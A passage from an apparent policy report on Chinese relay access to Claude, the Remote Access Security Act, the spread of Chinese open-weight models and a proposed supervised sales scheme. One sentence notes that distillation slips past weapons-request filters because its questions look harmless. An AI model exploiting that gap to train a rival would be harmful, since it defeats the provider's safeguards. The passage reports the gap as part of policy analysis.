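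The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January, deals mainly with chips. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department does not currently treat cloud computing as an export, so a Chinese company may be able to rent chips abroad that it could not buy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged the Senate to prioritize the bill.

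The Remote Access Security Act's effect on the sale of tokens depends on which version becomes law. The House text covers a foreigner's access over a network to any "item" under American jurisdiction, according to CongressDocket, a site that tracks legislation. The Commerce Department might try to stretch that to include the chips or the model behind a chatbot. The Senate text covers only infrastructure services, meaning the rental of computing power, to customers in listed countries. Relay customers don't rent computing power, so the Senate version would probably not affect the gray market in tokens. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate definition is too narrow even for chips.

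The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). If it has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The switch to Chinese models

A customer who loses Claude can look for another relay or switch to a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In February 2025, Dario Amodei told Jordan Schneider, the host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that customers cared about how strong a model was and showed little sign of preferring open weights for their own sake. But a joint report published in November 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customize and close to the best in performance, and that the United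 States has no open-weight rival at the same price and quality. If American companies choose these models freely, a programmer in Shenzhen who keeps losing Claude accounts has even more reason to use them.

Her switch would count as a success for the region line, but it would give Chinese developers another user. The provider also can no longer monitor anyone who switches in order to do harm. Amodei told Schneider that DeepSeek had done worse than almost any other model in Anthropic's test of dangerous biological information, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever", though he did not think models posed this danger at the time.

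Relays exist because many programmers still find Claude worth the trouble of getting access. According to IAPS, the British government estimated in the spring that the leading Chinese open-weight models were about eight months behind the American frontier. If dangerous abilities spread with the same delay, a safety tier keeps them out of general circulation for about eight months. That may be long enough for banks and hospitals to fix security flaws, but the protection is temporary.

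Amodei denied in July that Anthropic wants open models banned, as some of its critics suspect, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He called models without dangerous abilities a public good and argued that a ban would mostly bind legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to be the attackers. A ban would not affect people in China. He also acknowledged that it would protect Anthropic from competition.

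### Selling openly, under supervision

Providers could also compete with the relays. In the same ChinaTalk interview, Amodei called renting a model to China for work on drugs or energy "a useful form of trade" and said it should happen. The provider would block requests about subjects such as hydrogen bombs or tracking nuclear submarines.

Seven months later, Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies wherever they operate. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic that December, presented the rule as part of a duty to put American national security first. The rule conflicts in practice with Amodei's proposal, which would sort requests by purpose rather than customers by owner. Anthropic based the rule on what Beijing can compel companies to do, so a drug company's good intentions would not remove the concern. A filter on weapons requests would also miss distillation, because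 the questions used to teach a rival model to program are harmless in themselves.

Supervision could deal with some of this. If Anthropic sold named hospitals and universities only its ordinary models, and limited each institution to 30,000 exchanges a month, a campaign the size of the one it attributes to Alibaba (151 million exchanges in three months) would need almost 1,700 institutions. Each would have a contract to lose, unlike the villager whose name is on a relay's account. Anthropic would also know who these users were, which it does not know now.

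Evidence that customers would use an official service is indirect. Russian businesses spent five to seven times as much with taxed aggregators as with the cheaper sole traders, and a buyer on Taobao paid $7 more than Anthropic's price for a subscription that was easy to get. Researchers who had used relays for 187 papers would have good reason to want a model they could trust. But a student who pays one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens would probably not start paying seven, so an official service at full price would leave the cheapest part of the market to the relays.

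A lawful service could make the gray market harder for criminals to use, since a dangerous customer would have fewer people to share the cost of accounts with and to hide among. This would help the safety tier a little, provided the lawful service did not include the restricted models.

Few people in Washington publicly support the proposal, and the bills there would all tighten access. In Iran, a provider would also face an embargo, and in Russia it would have to check each customer against the sanctions lists. American law poses fewer obstacles in China, but a chatbot for the Chinese public would need clearance from the country's internet regulator. That regulator is investigating two Chinese companies over data that reached Anthropic, so a hospital in Shanghai would probably need Beijing's approval as well as Anthropic's before it sent patient records to Claude.
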